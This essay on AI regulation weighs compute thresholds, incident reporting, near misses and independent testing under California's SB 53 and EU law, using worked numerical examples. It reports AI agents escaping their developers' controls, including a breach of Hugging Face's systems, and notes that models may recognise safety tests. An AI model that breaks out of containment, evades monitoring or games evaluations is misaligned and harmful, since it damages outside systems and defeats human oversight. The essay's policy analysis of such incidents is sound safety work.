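An investigation helps most if other companies hear about it. Several developers had similar escapes within a few months, which suggests that a warning from the first developer might have prevented some of the later ones. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to other developers. LawAI proposes allowing confidential alerts to developers with the same weakness. GovAI also proposes requiring the company that had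 the incident to write a plan for fixing the failure, and having someone check that the company fixed it.

### Protecting companies that report

GovAI also wants to reward companies for being open about incidents, as do Bastians and Herbosch. GovAI suggests trying safe harbours, similar to the protection from punishment that Gailmard and colleagues proposed for companies that report promptly and openly. Bastians and Herbosch propose a milder version for the EU, in which the AI Office would treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and focus on monitoring rather than punishing them.

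A safe harbour weakens the deterrent that makes companies careful. It is easiest to justify for near misses, where there is no victim to compensate and the regulator would otherwise learn nothing. Once an agent has broken into another company's systems, that company may want damages, and it would be hard to defend a rule that took away its claim because the agent's developer had reported the break-in on time. Limiting the safe harbour to government penalties would preserve that claim, but the risk of being sued would still give developers a reason not to report.

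For now, much of what gets reported depends on companies' goodwill. In September 2026, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting what it calls misalignment and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Voluntary disclosure is better than none, but Bastians and Herbosch note that competition or internal concerns could change how open a company chooses to be.

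### What California may do next

California released its recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would expand incident reporting and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for containing their models and shutting them down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

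These are only proposals, so SB 53's definition stays the same until the legislature changes it. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Meanwhile, New York and Illinois will begin applying essentially the same definition, which did not cover the Hugging Face incident.

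### The case against reporting more

The definitions were at least partly deliberately narrow, and there are good reasons to be wary of a duty to report anything that might have gone wrong. One is that it could produce too many reports.

Suppose a developer runs 50 million agent tasks a year, and an agent gets around a restriction in one task out of 10,000. A rule that covered every such event would produce 5,000 reports a year. If the developer spent 20 hours investigating each one, it would need about 56 full-time staff, assuming each works 1,800 hours a year. If officials spent four hours reading each report, the regulator would need about 11. If only one in 100 of these events affected an outside system, the 50 that mattered most could easily get lost among the other 4,950.

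Vague terms add to the cost, because a company that might face a fine needs legal advice on every doubtful case. DLA Piper (2025) observed that the AI Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident undefined or only loosely described, and that industry had widely criticised the resulting confusion. Near misses would be even harder to define. Companies could respond by reporting everything, which would overwhelm the regulator, or by reporting as little as their lawyers thought they could defend.

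A developer that expects a prosecution or a lawsuit will also be careful about what it puts in a report. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US law against hacking requires intentional access without authorisation, which is hard to prove when no person told the agent to break in. LawAI nevertheless thinks that prosecutors should test whether the law applies to developers, and that Congress should extend it to reckless developers. The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing helps only partly, because the facts in the report may still be damaging.

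Some people also doubt that the incidents reveal much about AI. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the failures happened because the companies had built faulty test environments, not because the models outsmarted them, and that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them. If so, requiring those standards might do more good than requiring reports. But Thallam's preferred remedy includes incident reporting, which Congress could plausibly introduce, and someone has to investigate an escape before anyone can say whether the model or the environment caused it.

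The objections about volume and cost are strongest against a rule that treats every event alike. In the example, the developer could file a separate report within days for each of the 50 events that affected outside systems, and send the regulator a quarterly count of the rest. An official could read the 50 reports in 200 hours. The count would require little beyond good logs, and if the developer also reported its total number of agent tasks, the regulator would have the base rate that NHTSA's crash counts lack.

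## How can triggers be combined?

Legislators can combine triggers in three main ways. They can use them in sequence, where an easily checked trigger determines who must take a more demanding test, and the test result determines which safeguards follow. They can join them with "and", so that a duty applies only if every condition is met. California's reporting duty already works this way, because it applies only when a listed incident involves a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They can also join triggers with "or", so that a duty applies if any one condition is met.

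### A cheap filter before an expensive test

Heim and Koessler would first use compute to decide which models need testing, then test those models. This follows from their more general principle that the cruder a proxy is, the less burdensome and less final the duty attached to it should be.

Other regulators use sequences too. In an ecological risk assessment, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a fuller study only if it does. EU data protection law requires an impact assessment from organisations that process personal data "on a large scale". Member states set different thresholds for "large scale", mostly based on the number of people affected.

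Suppose developers release 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous. A compute threshold flags 15 of the dangerous models (75%) and 98 of the harmless ones (10%). A test costs $2 million per model, detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Testing all 1,000 models would cost $2 billion and find 16 of the 20 dangerous ones. Testing only the 113 above the threshold would cost $226 million and find 12.

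Finding the other four would therefore cost about $440 million each. That is too much to spend on preventing most harms, but not on preventing a catastrophe. A better test wouldn't help much. Even a perfect one would find only 15 dangerous models, because the other five would never be tested.

### What "and" and "or" do to misses and false alarms

Now suppose that incident reports catch 60% of dangerous models and wrongly draw attention to 5% of harmless ones. If the two triggers make their mistakes independently, the shares of dangerous models they catch together are:

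"and": 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45

"or": 1 − (0.25 × 0.40) = 0.90

| Rule | Dangerous models caught, out of 20 | Harmless models flagged, out of 980 | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 15 | 98 | 13% |
| Incident reports alone | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| Compute "and" incident reports | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| Compute "or" incident reports | 18 | 142 | 11% |

Joining triggers with "or" catches twice as many dangerous models as joining them with "and", but flags nearly 30 times as many harmless ones. "Or" suits a light duty, such as notifying a regulator. "And" is easier to defend when the duty is burdensome, such as withdrawing a model from sale, provided another safeguard covers the 11 dangerous models it misses.

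The 2023 US executive order combined training compute with the type of training data. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. By July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold, but researchers had estimated that one was above the biological threshold. Heim and Koessler were unsure that the lower threshold made sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, so the threshold could cover many developers, and data quality matters more to what these tools can do.

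### When two triggers miss the same models

The 90% figure depends on the two triggers making unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely. For example, both could miss a small model that anyone can download, because it may be below the compute threshold and its developer may never hear what people do with it. If incident reports miss every dangerous model that the compute threshold misses, "or" catches 75%, the same as compute alone, while "and" catches 60%. If the two triggers never miss the same dangerous model, "or" catches 100% of dangerous models, while "and" catches 35%.

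False alarms can also overlap, because a large, popular model will attract many complaints even if it is harmless. If every harmless model with an incident report is also above the compute threshold, an "or" rule flags 98 harmless models instead of 142, but an "and" rule flags 49 instead of 5. Assuming that false alarms are independent can therefore make an "and" rule look much more precise than it is.

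It is better to pair compute with a trigger that works where compute fails. Reports from victims and independent researchers are more useful for this than reports from large developers, who mostly know about their own models.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest another combination, in which developers could be exempt from some mandatory reporting if they do enough verifiable testing before release and publish a summary. This would reward testing but remove a check on the tests, because regulators particularly need a report when a model passes a flawed test and then causes harm.

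### How SB 53's incident duty inherits the compute threshold

In AGORA's text of SB 53, all four kinds of critical safety incident depend on the term "frontier model", either directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it. In the example, incident reports alone would reveal 12 dangerous models, but under a law built like SB 53 they would reveal only 9, because the other three are below the compute threshold. Developers don't have to give the state any safety information about models below the threshold, so an incident report might have been the only warning.

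The wording may also leave out models still in training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than that. If a model escaped during training, after 6 × 10^25 operations, its developer could argue that it wasn't yet a frontier model.

LawAI proposes attaching the duty to the developer instead of the model, which would close both gaps at frontier developers. The duty would also apply to their models trained with less than 10^26 operations, and LawAI expects models below that level to soon be more capable than today's best. OpenAI would be covered if any of its models had crossed the threshold, so nobody would need to establish how much compute went into the internal model behind the Hugging Face breach.

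How much this would help depends on who makes the dangerous smaller models. If three of the five dangerous models below the threshold come from developers that have also trained a larger model, the duty would cover 18 dangerous models and produce reports on about 11, compared with 9 now and 12 with no compute condition.

The proposal still wouldn't cover a company that has never trained a frontier model. Matias and Zhang write that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. Someone can build such a tool on another company's model without training anything.

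LawAI's change is worth making because a duty to report requires little of a developer until something happens. The same reasoning supports extending that duty to smaller companies for the most serious events, such as a death or an autonomous cyberattack. SB 53 uses its compute threshold partly to avoid burdening these companies. That is a good reason to spare them a safety framework or constant monitoring, but a weak one for excusing them from reporting serious events they already know about.

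Other laws can partly make up for a reporting rule that is too narrow. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to it. But someone has to know about an event before they can sue over it, and OpenAI had announced this one.

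### Correcting an input trigger after something goes wrong

Policymakers can also use outcomes to change the input trigger itself. In the EU, the Commission can do this one model at a time, by designating a model below the compute threshold after an alert from its scientific panel. Bommasani and colleagues mention a broader correction in California, where legislators have amended the data-breach law several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared.

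Reclassifying a whole type of product can take years. The FDA used to put surgical mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse in its middle risk class, which let manufacturers use the quicker 510(k) route. In October 2008 it warned doctors about complications, after receiving more than 1,000 reports in three years about mesh used for prolapse and incontinence. It moved mesh for vaginal repair of prolapse into the highest risk class in January 2016, more than seven years after the warning. Manufacturers then had until July 2018 to apply for approval, and in April 2019 the FDA ordered the last of these products off the market.

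California has moved faster on AI incidents. Its governor published recommendations in November 2026, about four months after the Hugging Face breach, although the legislature still has to act on them. This was probably faster partly because the breach was a single, well-publicised event, whereas evidence against the mesh built up one patient at a time.

A scheduled review can fix problems in a law without waiting for a scandal, but only in the parts of the law it covers. SB 53's annual review covers the definitions that determine which models and developers are subject to the law, but not the definition of a critical safety incident, which was the main problem in the Hugging Face case.

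A year is also a long time between reviews. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed to train an equally capable model every nine months, training that takes 10^26 operations will take about 4 × 10^25 a year later. Heim and Koessler recommended checking at least every couple of months whether the threshold in the American executive order needed updating.

They also describe thresholds that move automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. That would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP today if Grok 4 is still the largest. Such a threshold would keep regulators focused on the leading developers. But it would rise as training runs grew, releasing older models from supervision even if they were as dangerous as before.

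Any review also needs evidence from both sides of the threshold. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and others, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policies. If developers must report incidents only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a reviewer might see 50 incidents above the threshold and none below it, and wrongly conclude that the threshold is in the right place. Regulators also need test results to judge whether a rule is too strict, because incident reports are poor evidence of this. Nobody files a report when a safeguard turns out to be unnecessary.

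### Comparing the six triggers

| Trigger | Measurability | Lag | Gaming | Fit with the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Easy for developers, hard for outsiders to verify | None, because developers can estimate it before training | Moderate: developers can distil a larger model or stop just below the threshold | Rough, and getting worse as algorithms improve |
| Intended use | Easy to read in the seller's documents | None for declared uses, but possibly very long for others | Easy: sellers can rewrite the description | Good for unfair decisions, poor for deliberate misuse |
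| Test results | Expensive, with little agreement on methods | Short, because tests can come before release | Moderate to easy: developers can choose weak tests, and models may recognise them | Good if the test resembles real use |
| Disparities | Simple arithmetic, if someone records each group's results | Days to years, depending on the number of people | Moderate: employers can change who applies or the stage they measure | Good for finding possible discrimination, but not proof of it |
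| Near misses | Hard to define and easy to overlook | Weeks to months in the 2026 cases | Easy: companies can decide that nothing important happened | Good if the same flaw could cause serious harm |
| Harm | Clear for a car crash, unclear for a missed diagnosis | Longest, because the damage comes first | Moderate: companies can omit facts or avoid looking | Close for harms that have happened, useless for preventing the first catastrophe |

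Compute works well as a first trigger and test results as a second, because compute is easy to measure and tests fit the risk better. Intended use and disparities in outcomes also complement each other. A description of a product's purpose can trigger record-keeping before the first sale, and the records can then reveal problems that aren't in the description.

### Triggers for a hiring tool

Rules for a hiring tool should start with its use, not its training compute. They should cover a tool if its seller markets it for ranking or rejecting applicants, or if an employer uses it that way. Because either condition is enough, a seller can't avoid the rules by calling its product a writing aid.

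It would also cover many harmless tools, so the initial duties should be light. The seller or employer would register the tool and record how many people in each group the tool passes. An employer couldn't exempt itself by saying that a recruiter makes the final decision. That kind of discretion led to null compliance in New York.

A disparity would trigger a review only if it was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. For example, the rule could require a z-score above 1.96 and an impact ratio below 0.95. The 0.95 threshold is a policy choice, and legislators could reasonably pick another.

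| Result | z | Impact ratio | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass | 2.1 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women pass | 0.9 | 0.67 | No, but keep collecting data |
| 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women pass | 7.1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,850 of 10,000 women pass | 2.1 | 0.97 | No |

The seller should combine results from all its customers. If a screener passes 50% of men and 45% of women, the z-score for the gap would typically reach 1.96 after about 770 applicants of each sex. An employer with 200 applicants of each sex a month would need almost four months to reach that number, while a seller with 100 such customers would need little more than a day. But the rule should fix the dates of the checks, because someone who checks every day will eventually find a gap that arose by chance.

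A credible complaint should also be enough to start a review, since some groups, such as people with a particular disability, may be too small for statistics to reveal a gap. The employer would then have to justify the tool, and the seller would have to look for a version that works as well but has a smaller gap between groups. Some people will be unfairly rejected before the trigger operates. This is easier to accept than harm from a pathogen would be, because the employer can invite rejected applicants to apply again.

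### Triggers for a frontier model

Regulators can't wait for a frontier model to cause the harm they most want to prevent, so they should require testing if the model crosses a compute threshold, if it is involved in a serious incident or near miss, or if independent experts raise an alarm. Using the earlier figures, testing every model that meets either of the first two triggers would cover 160 models, cost $320 million, and find about 14 of the 20 dangerous ones. Testing all 1,000 models would find 16 but cost $2 billion.

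These figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that the two triggers' errors are independent. Models tested because of an incident may also have done some damage already.

Test results would then determine which safeguards apply. If the results were unclear, the safeguards would apply until the developer showed that the model was safely below the capability threshold, as Anthropic's policy required in 2025. The developer shouldn't be the only one to interpret the results. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed laws to set up a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, so California may soon have more people who can check developers' results.

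Near misses would prompt most corrections to the rules. If a model got around its developer's controls, the developer would have to report it, regardless of the model's training compute, and retest any other models that might have the same flaw. If tests showed that a model below the compute threshold had a dangerous ability, the regulator would have to consider lowering the threshold. Actual harm would trigger an investigation and, in an emergency, a shutdown, but the regulator wouldn't rely on harm to discover dangers. Intended use and disparities would matter only once someone built a product such as a hiring tool on the model, and the rules for that product would then apply as well.

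Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' escape even if they had never reached Hugging Face. It would also have had to retest GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether it could have done that before releasing the model depends on how soon it noticed the escape.
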